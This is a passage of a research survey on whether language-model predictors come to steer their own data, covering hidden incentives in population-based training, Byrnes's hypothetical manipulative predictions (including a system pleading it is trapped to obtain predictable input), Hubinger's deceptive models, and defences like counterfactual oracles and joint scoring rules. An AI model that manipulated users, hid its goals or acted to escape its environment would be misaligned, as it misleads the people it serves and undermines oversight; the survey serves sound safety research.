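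Pre-training does not reward a predictor for changing its data, because the text already exists when training begins and the model's weights cannot affect it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) calls this kind of training consequence-blind.

Even when outputs affect the data, a training program may follow only the fitting term. In the example of the newspaper with mild influence, 0.6 was the only accurate forecast and 0.65 the best-scoring one. At a forecast of 0.65, the true probability is 0.6125. Because the forecast is above the true probability, the fitting term pushes it down, at a rate of 0.15 points of score per unit of probability. The steering term pushes it up at the same rate, so training that followed both terms would stay at 0.65, while training that follows only the fitting term returns to 0.6.

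### Three kinds of short-sightedness

People often call language models myopic, and the word has caused confusion because it can have three meanings. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes them.

Language models are not myopic in the sense of never taking later text into account, because the next token often depends on what comes after it. Byrnes (2019), in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, gives the example of a sentence that begins "I bought". Whether "a" or "an" comes next depends on the following word, so a good predictor has to estimate what that word will be. Similarly, predicting a strong chess player's next move may require working out the opponent's reply.

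Training shapes a language model's computation at each token partly to improve its predictions of later ones, so the model also isn't myopic in the sense that training optimises each prediction for its own accuracy alone. In a transformer, the standard architecture, the computation at each position can use intermediate results from earlier positions, and the gradient flows back through these connections. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", for instance, it starts retrieving the tower's location, although the next word is probably "is". If the model has limited computing power, training may therefore make its current prediction slightly worse to make a later one better.

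That trade-off exists only because computing power is limited. The log loss on a whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, and the true conditional probabilities minimise all of those losses at once, so a model with unlimited capacity would not have to accept a higher loss on one token to reduce the loss on another.

Blocking the gradient in the connections between positions can remove the trade-off. The post describes informal experiments with four ordinary transformers and four blocked ones, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Blocking barely reduced performance in the smallest model, but the reduction grew with model size. The post gives no figures and includes a warning not to treat the results as strong evidence.

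The remaining kind of myopia is blindness to consequences, the only kind that affects whether a predictor steers. In a comment on the post, Oesterheld used a toy model to show that a network can look ahead and trade accuracy at one time for accuracy at another while remaining blind to consequences. The model must predict z₁ from x, and then z₂ from x and z₁. A component f turns x into an internal summary, g₁ predicts z₁ from the summary, and g₂ predicts z₂ from the summary and z₁. During training, g₂ receives the true z₁, whatever g₁ predicted.

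Suppose that z₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0, z₂ is always 0, but after a 1 it takes one of eight equally likely values, so even a perfect predictor has a loss of 2.08. In a rollout, the model could make z₂ easier to predict by producing more zeros, but training does not reward this. If g₁ raises its probability for 0 to 90 per cent, its average loss on z₁ rises from 0.69 to 1.20, while the average loss on z₂ stays at 1.04 because the true z₁ is still 1 half the time.

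The shared component f makes trade-offs because it serves both predictions. If z₁ is easy to predict, f will use most of its capacity for z₂. But training doesn't reward f for influencing what g₁ outputs.

This changes if training feeds g₁'s own output to g₂ and lets the gradient flow back through it. In Oesterheld's example, x is a whole number, z₁ is the x-th Fibonacci number, z₂ is the next one, and g₂ is too small to compute Fibonacci numbers on its own. For x = 10, g₁ could output 55.0000000000034, encoding the ninth number, 34, in the decimals of the tenth. g₂ could then add 55 and 34 to get z₂, which is 89. Under normal training, g₂ receives exactly 55, so the extra decimals don't help. With the gradient flowing through the output, f would do better if g₁ did calculations that help g₂, even though its prediction of z₁ would be somewhat less accurate.

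### How the steering term gets in

The same thing can happen on a larger scale if a developer simulates the forecaster's readers and computes gradients through the simulation. Training then adjusts the forecaster's weights according to how its reports affect the simulated readers.

Outside such simulations, training cannot follow a gradient through the world. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradients, only tracks effects that pass through the operations in the training program. Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, illustrates this with row-hammering, in which a program accesses one part of a computer's memory so fast that bits flip in a neighbouring part. Suppose some weights happened to trigger this and falsely lower the recorded loss. Backpropagation would still follow the gradient of the loss as written in the program, so it would be as likely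 to remove this behaviour as to keep it. Training by trial and error, which tries out changes to the weights and keeps those that lower the recorded loss, would find the corruption and strengthen it.

Reinforcement learning estimates the steering term from experience. In its simplest form, it makes an output more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. If a developer rewards a chatbot for each answer as a whole, the opening words are reinforced according to everything they led to. A model trained this way is not consequence-blind, at least within one conversation. But the reward is a grade from a person or a program, so the model learns to steer towards good grades, whether or not doing so makes its inputs more predictable. This only weakly supports the idea that loops turn predictors into agents, because the same reward could have trained a network that had never learned to predict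 anything.

### Selection among copies

Developers also train several versions of a model and keep those that do best. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether such selection can make a learner exploit its influence on its data when gradient descent alone would not. They say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not learn it even with unlimited capacity and experience.

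In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first number's variance falls to zero for one step whenever the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5. Predicting zero for both numbers minimizes the expected squared error on the current step. If the first number's usual variance is also 1, a learner that does this has an expected squared error of 2 per step. A learner that keeps its second prediction just above 0.5 has an expected error of about 1.25, because this adds about 0.25 to the error on the second number but eliminates the error of 1 on the first.

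Ordinary gradient descent doesn't take this reduction in error into account. Each step compares the prediction with the number that appeared and moves the prediction back towards zero. Krueger and colleagues report that learners trained this way almost never exploited their effect on the data.

The experiment then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, it ranks the learners, overwrites the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The loss being minimised stays the same. But random data make predictions wander, so some learners will have a second prediction above 0.5 shortly before the ranking. This makes their first number predictable, so they rank highly and pass on the weights that produce the high second prediction. Learners in large populations often failed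 the test, and failure became more common as populations grew or rankings became more frequent.

Krueger and colleagues' second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its past self. In any round, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating, but having cooperated in the previous round adds a full point. Always cooperating earns 0 per round and always defecting earns −0.5. The learners were set to maximise only the current round's reward, so they should defect. As in the first test, the basic algorithm did so, but population-based training often did not.

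It failed even when the ranking took place after every step, which is surprising because that leaves no time for an investment to bring a return. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is probably receiving the reward for that. To test the explanation based on time, they used an outer training loop that rewarded the sum over a set number of steps. This produced cooperation only when the sum covered more than one step, which fits the explanation. To test the explanation based on correlation, they used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns, without selection and without counting future rewards. In three of five runs it went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Whenever it defected for several rounds in a row, it received the low rewards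 that its own defections had caused, and its estimate for defecting fell.

A developer can therefore specify a short-sighted objective and still get a learner that behaves as if its objective included later steps. Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit of its action goes to another learner. This brought the results of both tests back to near the baseline, except that with ten learners and a ranking after every step, up to 20 per cent of the moves were still cooperative.

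It did not work well in their third experiment, a simulated news site. A recommender predicted which type of article each visitor would click. Visitors grew more interested in the type it put at the top, and those who disliked the top article became less likely to return. With 20 recommenders ranked every ten steps, population-based training reached high accuracy sooner than ordinary training and changed the audience faster. In many runs, only one type of visitor was left after a few hundred steps. Population-based training changed the audience more than ordinary training only when the recommenders were more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that, it changed the audience less.

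These learners were tiny, and the predictor in the first test has only two adjustable numbers. The experiments show that the loss function alone doesn't determine whether training is consequence-blind, but we can't infer from them how strong the effect would be in a language model. That depends on what data developers use to compare versions of a model. A version that made its users more predictable would have an advantage if each version were ranked on conversations with its own users, but not if all versions were ranked on the same held-out text, which none of them could have influenced.

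### An explanation that spreads

Kulveit and Hadshar believe ordinary retraining can do something similar. In their example of the formula, users spread its explanation. From this they conclude that training will select computations that have shifted the world's text toward their own outputs.

The next training run, however, compares different weights for the new model on a single corpus. A computation that predicts the popular explanation lowers the loss, but it would lower it by the same amount if a schoolteacher had made the explanation popular. If earlier models have made the web easier to predict, the loss is lower for every candidate set of weights. No candidate gets a lower loss than the others for having caused the change, so the gradient still contains only the fitting term.

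The selection that does occur is among texts. Suppose that 10 per cent of explanations of the formula use version A, that a model reproduces this share, and that readers repeat A 1.5 times as often as the alternatives. If these repetitions make up a tenth of the next corpus and the rest keeps the old proportions, A's share rises to 10.4 per cent in one generation and to about 15 per cent in ten. If the whole corpus passed through the model and its readers each time, A's share would reach about 86.5 per cent after ten generations. The strength of this selection depends on how much of the corpus comes from models and how strongly readers prefer some versions to others.

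This counts as steering by selection, since later models give explanation A partly because of what it did to readers. The chain of models, readers and developers would also adapt slowly if readers' tastes changed. But the same is true of a dictionary whose editors record how people use words and whose readers copy its definitions. The loop spreads whatever people like to repeat, and that need not make text more predictable. None of the models in the example has to produce text for the sake of its effects, so the example supports Kulveit and Hadshar's claim that a loop can have such effects without anything resembling intentions. It gives much less support to the idea that retraining turns the predictor itself into an agent.

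Continuous updating can also change a model's predictions without rewarding it for steering. Byrnes imagines people secretly watching a model's predictions about share prices. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Predicted rises therefore tend to come true, while predicted falls often don't, and the model gradually stops predicting falls. The fitting term alone causes this drift into self-fulfilling predictions, as it does for the newspaper that refits its forecast every month. Byrnes suggests giving the model data on what people did with its predictions, so that it can learn that the buyers moved the price.

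### Could steering arise without a reward?

Training can also produce behaviour that it never directly rewarded. Byrnes has argued both for and against the possibility that steering might be an example. He suggested in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, in mid-2019, that systems trained purely on prediction could become safe sources of answers. A few weeks later he described how such a system might become manipulative.

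Suppose a developer asks a system to name a promising material for solar cells, then trains it on journal articles about whatever it names, and the system has learned about this arrangement. It is choosing between pyrite, whose literature is full of implausible claims, and hematite, whose literature is clear. If the system judges each answer together with the articles that would follow, the hematite combination is more coherent. The system may then answer "hematite" because of the articles it would be trained on next.

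A commenter called interstice objected that a consistent set of probabilities wouldn't behave like this. Suppose the system gives pyrite a probability of 0.6 and hematite 0.4, and any particular article has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after "pyrite" and 1 in 100 after "hematite". The most likely complete text is then about hematite (0.004 against 0.0006), because the probability for pyrite is spread over more articles. A program that samples one token at a time will still answer "pyrite" 60 per cent of the time. The distortion arises only if a program searches for the most likely complete text.

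Byrnes accepted the logic but doubted that real systems would always follow it. If a system learns that a likely answer leads to unlikely articles, it should conclude that the articles are more likely than it thought. It might instead wrongly conclude that the answer is less likely, as people do when they reject a claim because they dislike its implications.

In his other example, a system in the middle of a confusing file outputs a plea that it is trapped in a computer chip and needs an input of zeros. The plea is meant to get someone to supply zeros, which are easy to predict. Interstice replied that gradient descent would discourage this. The plea is a bad prediction where it occurs, and training penalises it for that, however easy the following tokens are to predict.

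In the comments on the post, Byrnes agreed that training doesn't reward looking for predictable data. He thought the behaviour could arise as a side effect of habits that training does reward, such as searching for patterns everywhere, including in the model's own processing, and choosing the most plausible larger context for a passage. Another commenter pointed out that looking ahead gives no information to a system that only learns the probability of the next token given the past. It might help a system that fills in blanks anywhere in a text, which could check its guesses in both directions, but the commenter was not convinced that training would encourage strategic behaviour.

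By 2021 Byrnes was more optimistic, describing the pyrite error as one of many that a learning system would probably correct in time. He also noted that most predictive training is really "postdictive", because the model guesses something that has already happened and its guess can't change the answer.

His central claim was about "4th-wall-breaking processing", his term for a system carrying out a step of its computation because of that step's expected effects in the outside world. He argued that gradient descent builds up an ability gradually, when having a little more of it slightly lowers the loss. A predictor trained on fixed data predicts no better when it starts doing a little of this processing, so gradient descent doesn't push it to do more. He called this a low-confidence hunch.

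Hubinger replied that a behaviour can appear without any reward if it is part of the simplest network that does the task well. He worried most about deceptive models, which have goals of their own and perform well in training for strategic reasons. Byrnes thought this was plausible for a robot, which needs to plan to succeed. But he argued that a predictor doesn't need to plan actions in the real world, so one without that ability should be simpler and predict equally well. Byrnes anticipated the objection that such planning might come automatically with abilities that prediction does require, such as modelling the world and searching over strategies. Hubinger confirmed that this was basically his view.

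Neither had evidence that would settle this. Byrnes's argument seems right about which way gradients on fixed data push a model. It applies less to how a trained model will generalise once it has influence. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists that kind of generalisation among the ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even if training never computes gradients through the predictions' effects on the world. Another is learning to search over possible predictions and pick the one with the highest expected score.

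Byrnes also conceded that a predictor could model someone who wants to break out of a simulation, and that carrying out that person's steps might affect the computer the predictor runs on. This is a further danger of imitating an agent, even if training never rewarded the predictor for steering.

### Tests on language models

The tests from 2020 are hard to apply to a pre-trained language model because they were designed to evaluate learning algorithms. The tester has to give the finished model a goal. If the goal is given in a prompt, the result may depend on the wording, and the model may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma simply because people in its training text do. Fine-tuning the model on the game avoids this dependence on wording, but then any failure may be due to the fine-tuning method. The model's training text may also have included descriptions of the test.

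In 2022, two researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models and the InstructGPT models derived from them by further training. They wrote more than 1,000 prompts that asked for a random choice, with equal probability, between options A and B, one of which contained something toxic, such as profanity or misinformation. They then measured the probability that each model gave to the letters "A" and "B". The letters themselves are harmless, so if a model avoided the toxic option's letter, its choice seemed to depend on the words it would have to produce next. Three of the four InstructGPT models favored the non-toxic option, while the original GPT-3 models gave the two options nearly equal probability.

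The researchers later decided that the result didn't show non-myopia. The toxic text was already in the prompt next to its letter, so a model could have learned to avoid letters that appear beside such text without accounting for the future. The sample was also less varied than it looked, because the prompts combined about 32 pairs of options with about 25 templates.

A planned follow-up would compare prompts that require the model to repeat the whole option with prompts that require only its letter. A stronger aversion to rude options in the first group would suggest that the model is avoiding the text to come, but a pure predictor could show the same pattern. If it expects the speaker to be polite, it should expect them to avoid any letter that commits them to swearing. The probability of "A" already includes the probabilities of everything that might follow it, so accurately predicting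 a polite speaker looks the same as steering away from rude text.

OpenAI trained most of the tested InstructGPT models to imitate human demonstrations and model outputs that human raters had given top marks, although people often describe these models as products of reinforcement learning. Those outputs were selected for the quality of the whole answer, so even a clear positive result would have been about that selection and would not have shown that pre-training rewards steering. The roughly even results for the original GPT-3 models fit consequence-blind training, but they are weak evidence for it because a model with no aversion to toxic text would also choose evenly, however far ahead it looked.

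### Designs that keep a predictor passive

Several proposals are meant to ensure that a predictor never benefits from its influence. The counterfactual oracle, which Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed in 2017, is a question-answering system that is scored only on a small random fraction of questions. For those questions, a device hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and then scores the prediction. Since an unread answer can't affect the outcome, the system scores best by predicting honestly. People who read the other answers learn what would have happened if they hadn't read them, which is useful only if reading makes little difference or if they can allow for it. Byrnes adds that a hidden answer might still leak through a side channel. He prefers training on events that have already happened, where this problem doesn't arise.

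Stopping gradients is simpler. In Oesterheld's toy model, a developer who feeds g₁'s output to g₂ can have the training program treat that output as a fixed number. The gradient then can't flow back through it, so it no longer pushes f to manipulate g₁. Blocking gradients between positions in a transformer is a different technique, which prevents the model from preparing for later tokens but doesn't affect whether it steers. Stopping gradients also doesn't protect against selection among copies, because population-based training ranks the copies without using a gradient.

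One way to remove a forecast's influence is to ask for a separate prediction for each action people might take in response. Hudson, whose method has predictors compete against each other, gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. A predictor that optimises its score will report exactly 70 per cent, so these patients get no extra care and usually die, which keeps the forecast reasonably accurate. If the hospital instead asks for two predictions, one with extra care and one without, it can compare them and choose the better treatment.

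But the hospital can check only the prediction for the treatment it chose, which gives the predictor a new incentive to misreport. Under the quadratic score, honest predictions lead the hospital to give extra care, and the predictor's expected score is 0.68. If the predictor instead reports that 95 per cent of patients would die with extra care, the hospital gives none, and the honest prediction that 90 per cent will die without it has an expected score of 0.82. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive for a single predictor when the decision-maker always picks the action that looks best.

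Hudson avoids this result by using at least two predictors and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. For each treatment, the hospital relies on the most favourable prediction. If one of two predictors misreports its prediction about extra care and the other is truthful, the hospital gives the care, the first predictor gets −1.125 and the truthful one gets +1.125. If both misreport, the hospital gives no extra care and both get zero, but either could gain by switching to a truthful report. Making the outcome more predictable raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains from it. In the discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson gives the same reason why neither gains by making the world less predictable.

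Hudson proves that the decision-maker takes their preferred action in every equilibrium, and that only zero-sum scoring of this form guarantees it. In a toy environment, predictors trained with this scoring did not learn to manipulate the decision. The training also removed manipulation that predictors had already learned, and did so faster and more thoroughly than taking away the incentive to manipulate.

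The main proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities and treats the other reports as given. Two copies of the same language model may not meet these assumptions, because they would share many of the same mistakes and each might be able to guess what the other will say. The scheme also counters only the influence a predictor has through the choice of action. A predictor that could affect the outcome in another way could gain by making its rival's forecast wrong.

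## Models that take their own outputs as evidence

Feedback can lead a model into error even when nobody is training it, because its own output becomes part of its context. A word the model sampled looks the same as one a well-informed person wrote, so in a plain rollout the model infers the same things from its own guess as it would from that person's choice.

### Seeing a choice and making one

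Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. A model learns from recordings of demonstrators who know where the prize is and open the right box 90 per cent of the time. The recordings show which box each demonstrator opened and what was inside, but not what the demonstrator knew. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. When the model sees a demonstrator reach for box 1, Bayes' rule gives

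P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

This is correct because the demonstrator had a reason for choosing that box. When the model chooses instead, it has no information about the prize, so it gives each box a probability of 0.5, and the sampling program happens to draw box 1. Once that choice is in the context, the model applies the same formula and gives a probability of 0.9 to the prize being in box 1. If the program had drawn box 2, the model would have given box 2 the same 0.9.

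Causal inference, the study of how to reason about cause and effect from data, has a notation for this mistake. P(θ | a) is the probability of θ after someone observes a, when a came about in its usual way. P(θ | do(a)) is the probability of θ after something sets a from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Using the first is called conditioning, and using the second intervening. In the recordings, the demonstrator's knowledge of θ was the usual cause of a. A random draw cuts that link, so the choice carries no information about the prize:

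P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 0.5

A model that gives its answers a probability of 0.9 and is right half the time has an average log loss of 1.20, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives them 0.5. The error also compounds. If the model has to name a box again before looking inside, it repeats its first choice 82 per cent of the time, and after two matching choices it gives that box a probability of 98.8 per cent.

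Conditioning on its own outputs is correct when the model writes all of the text itself. A rollout that opens box 1 and then finds the prize there 90 per cent of the time has the same statistics as the recordings, and it is a plausible account of a demonstrator. Conditioning becomes a mistake in the interaction loop, where the box is real and the model's choice had no effect on its contents.

### Delusions and how to remove them

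Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues analysed this problem in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), using an expert who is always right, so that a single random choice makes the model certain. They call the result a self-delusion. It arises because θ is a confounder, a hidden common cause of the expert's choice and its outcome. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that this is their diagnosis of the common complaint that sequence models don't understand the cause and effect of their actions.

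Avoiding the mistake requires knowing what causes what. If a host hid the prize only after seeing which box the model chose, the choice could affect the prize's location, and intervening on the choice would give the same answer as conditioning on it.

Ortega and colleagues also tested repeated choices with a five-lever gambling machine. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model imitates the expert for twenty rounds without being told which lever is best.

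The model can get stuck because it counts its own pull as evidence. Suppose it has just pulled lever 3, and the two hypotheses are that lever 3 is best and that lever 1 is best. An expert would be six times as likely to pull lever 3 under the first hypothesis, so a model that conditions on its own pull multiplies the odds in favour of lever 3 by six. If the lever then fails to pay, the loss divides the odds by three, which still leaves them twice as high as before the pull. A model that treats the pull as an intervention leaves out the factor of six, so the same loss cuts the odds to a third of their previous value.

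In the three sample runs with conditioning, one model pulled a wrong lever 19 times out of 20, another mostly pulled a different wrong lever, and the third found the best one. In the three runs with intervening, the models tried several levers and by the end nearly always pulled the best one. These runs are only illustrations, and the published sequences are more repetitive than the stated probabilities suggest, since even a model certain of the best lever should pull a different one 40 per cent of the time.

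The hidden cause in a language model's data is whatever the writers knew that the text doesn't reveal. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper. People who name a paper's author usually know who it is, so the model treats its own guess as evidence and repeats the name with more confidence. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the context already reveals most of what the writers knew, and large when it is ambiguous. They add that if the model's text ends up in a web corpus, a later model trained on it will learn the delusion as fact.

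Their remedy, counterfactual teaching, requires an expert to be present during training. The model predicts the expert's action and then samples its own action, which is added to the context. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to that action. In the two-box problem, the expert's choice would match the model's random one only half the time, so the model would learn that its own choices carry no information about the prize. The training program also has to stop gradients at the sampled action, so the remedy doesn't reward the model for the effects of its outputs.

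A model trained this way behaves as if it picked a hypothesis about θ according to its probability and then did what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true. When a lever keeps failing, the model tries others. It looks more like an agent than the deluded model does and responds better to the results of its actions, although it learned this by imitation.

Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert. Once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a case with a different θ. More recordings don't help, because the hidden cause affects all of them. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem.

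### Retraining a model on its own games

Douglas and colleagues found that a model can also lose its delusions by training on the results of its own actions, without an expert. They tested this on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of the first ten never change, but those of the last five vary from game to game. The experts in the training data always knew the full code, so they never set the last five switches wrong. A small transformer that learned from these games became far too confident that its own settings would open the lock.

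The experimenters then let the model play, labelled its failures as failures, and trained it on the results. The gap between its predicted success rate and the true rate, measured by KL divergence (a standard way to compare two probability distributions), fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its accuracy at solving the lock hardly changed, rising from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because the feedback couldn't reveal the code.

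The same paper illustrates a related problem with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever comes next, and everything else loses. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the time after starting with a diamond. A model trained on their games and asked for the first move of a winning game will therefore choose a heart with probability 2/3. But a diamond would be the better opening for the model, because the same request would then lead it to play two more diamonds and win.

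Repeated retraining on winning games removes the problem. The probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and passes 99 per cent within ten rounds. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to an optimal strategy in any finite game of this type if the model initially gives every move some chance. They also tested a model that moved first in noughts and crosses against a random opponent, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5. Two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83.

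This loop turns a predictor into something that pursues a goal, but the goal comes from whoever asks for winning games. If nobody asked for wins and the model trained on all of its games, it would learn to predict the choices it already made. In the padlock experiment, which kept the failures, the loop improved the model's expectations but did not make it much better at opening the lock.

### How small errors add up

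Delusions would affect even a perfect predictor. Real predictors also make ordinary mistakes, and in a loop one mistake can lead to more. A model trained to imitate recorded drivers may steer slightly too far right and end up on the verge. None of those drivers went there, so the model has no examples of how to get back.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a model that makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert meets may make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of acting on its own. Ross and Bagnell had proved this bound in earlier work.

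A model that makes an error on one step in 1,000, and recovers from each error at once, would average 0.1 errors in 100 steps. If its first error instead made every later step wrong, it would average 4.9 errors in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200. Doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the errors in this second case because a longer run has more chances for a first error and more steps after it.

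In DAgger, the training method Ross and colleagues propose, the model acts, and an expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches. The model then trains on the growing collection of answers. If the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, the gap between the model's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to T. This resembles counterfactual teaching, but Ortega and colleagues point out that it solves a different problem. DAgger helps less as the model gets better at predicting the expert, whereas the delusion remains however good the predictor is.

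Growth with the square of the length is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies imitation with log loss and assumes that the model can represent the expert exactly. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the model uses one policy throughout, then for a given number of demonstrations the model's shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows at most in proportion to the length of the run. If the total reward is held fixed as runs get longer, the shortfall need not grow at all. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the models did no worse on longer runs by this normalised measure.

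For experts who act partly at random, however, Foster and colleagues show that growth with the square of the length can't be avoided in general. People who write text are such experts, since they can continue the same opening in many ways, and no real language model represents them exactly. In small language experiments, performance depended little on length, though the results were less clear-cut.

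Compounding error is a dynamical instability, not evidence of agency. The model doesn't produce its first wrong word because of what will follow. Delusion can look more purposeful, because the gambling model sticks to one lever. But if that lever stopped paying, the deluded model would become more confident in it with every losing pull. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, that makes it less of an agent than the model without the delusion.

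### Locating oneself by acting

In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov compare a deployed language model to a person with a delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences. They suggest that distinguishing the model's text from the user's could help. Chat software often labels each speaker's words, but a label only removes the delusion if the model has learned that its own words may have been guesses.

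They also argue that models will become more self-aware as the loop between their outputs and their training gets tighter. In their thought experiment, a person sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and has to work out which of the people on the screens is her. Knowing her hair colour would help, but it would work much better to wave a hand and see who on the screens does the same.

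Waving works because it is an intervention. She decides when to move, and nobody else on the screens has a reason to move at that moment. If she makes ten random movements to the left or right, someone moving independently at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching them all. Similarly, if a model produces an unusual phrase that later appears in its input, the phrase is good evidence that the model's outputs feed back into its inputs, provided that the model can connect the phrase with its earlier output.

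Training on interactions would reward a model for recognising its own choices. In the two-box problem, doing so can lower its loss from 1.20 to 0.69. This improvement comes from predicting what is in the box and doesn't depend on changing it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect a tighter feedback loop to make models steer results, but this requires the further assumptions of active inference, because a system can recognise its own actions without preferring one result to another.

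Self-recognition lets a forecaster pick out its own forecast among the causes of a bank run. One kind of steering requires this ability, because without it the forecaster can't calculate how its forecast will affect depositors.

### What models can predict about themselves

In *Looking Inward* (2025), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether language models have information about their own behaviour that other models can't learn from examples of it. They asked a model to predict something about its behaviour in a hypothetical case, for example the second character of its answer to a prompt, without writing out any reasoning. They then ran the prompt separately and compared the answer with the prediction.

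Before special training, models were poor at predicting their own behaviour. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six datasets and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting itself rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. Llama 70B, trained on GPT-4o's behaviour in the same way, predicted it correctly only 36.6 per cent of the time. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8 per cent. More examples wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000.

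In a further test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. On prompts where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, although it had seen no examples of self-prediction since the change. They suggest that a model internally works out what it would say and then identifies the property it was asked to predict. Self-prediction fails for long outputs, and the models couldn't, for example, predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. Self-prediction training also didn't consistently improve their performance on broader tests of self-knowledge or on coordinating with copies of themselves.

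*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage without special training. On its 796-item benchmark, models predicted their own behaviour better on average than other models did (p = 0.021). In one task, models had to name a particular word among the first ten of an upcoming answer. They scored between 38 and 60 per cent. In another, models saw one of their own responses and had to pick which of five similar questions had produced it. They scored between 36 and 61 per cent, against 20 per cent for guessing. A task in which models guessed a secret word from their own clues revealed little, because nearly every model scored above 90 per cent.

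Some apparent introspection may have a simpler explanation. Naphade and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to use randomly chosen words as the first or second words of its answers. The model then became better at predicting those words, although no training example had asked it to predict them. It had apparently learned to associate each prompt with a word and could use that association to answer a question about what it would say.

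Another experiment, the Second Chance Game from *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, tests self-prediction without asking models about themselves. A model sees a multiple-choice question it has answered before, without its earlier answer. The experimenters tell it that the answer was wrong and ask for a different one. To succeed reliably, it has to work out what it said the first time. Several models changed their answers more often than when the prompt said only that their response had been lost. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 also became less certain of their answers, which would happen if they were just adding randomness. The paper concludes that most of the models may have been using this or a similar substitute for self-prediction.

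These results make it plausible that a model could learn to tell which parts of its context it wrote, but none of the tests checks whether it would then stop treating those parts as evidence. Predicting its own behaviour isn't enough to make it stop. The model in the two-box problem correctly gives itself a 0.5 probability of choosing each box, but still treats its choice as evidence as soon as it has chosen.

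### Actions as beliefs that come true

In July 2026, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* proposed definitions of actions and goals for a system that only predicts. The post argues that training a model to satisfy people pushes it to represent what they expect of it, and therefore to represent itself. Software that carries out the model's outputs can then make its predictions about itself come true.

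On this account, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to come true when the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because believing it leads the predictor to grab the glass. A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and whose truth depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" isn't a goal because it happens whatever the predictor does, and "I will freeze" isn't one because it is unlikely. "I will be hydrated" is also self-fulfilling, so it would also count as an action under the first definition. An appendix therefore limits actions to the smallest set of beliefs through which the predictor affects the world.

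The definition of an action only works if it refers to intervening on the belief. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, but on 90 per cent of the days when a good forecaster expects rain. Read literally, the definition would make rain one of the forecaster's actions, because rain is more likely given that the forecaster expects it. To exclude such cases, the definition must require that setting the belief from outside would make rain more likely. This seems to be the intended reading, since the appendix requires the belief to "flow into" the fact.

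A more serious problem is that the definition of a goal includes side effects. Someone who takes a hay fever tablet may expect it to make them drowsy, but drowsiness isn't their goal. Similarly, if the forecaster in the bank-run example accounted for its own influence and monthly refitting brought its forecast to 0.9, a run would count as its goal, although refitting doesn't favour runs over calm. The definition also leaves out goals that seem unlikely at first, as the post acknowledges with the example of someone who hopes to win an Olympic medal.

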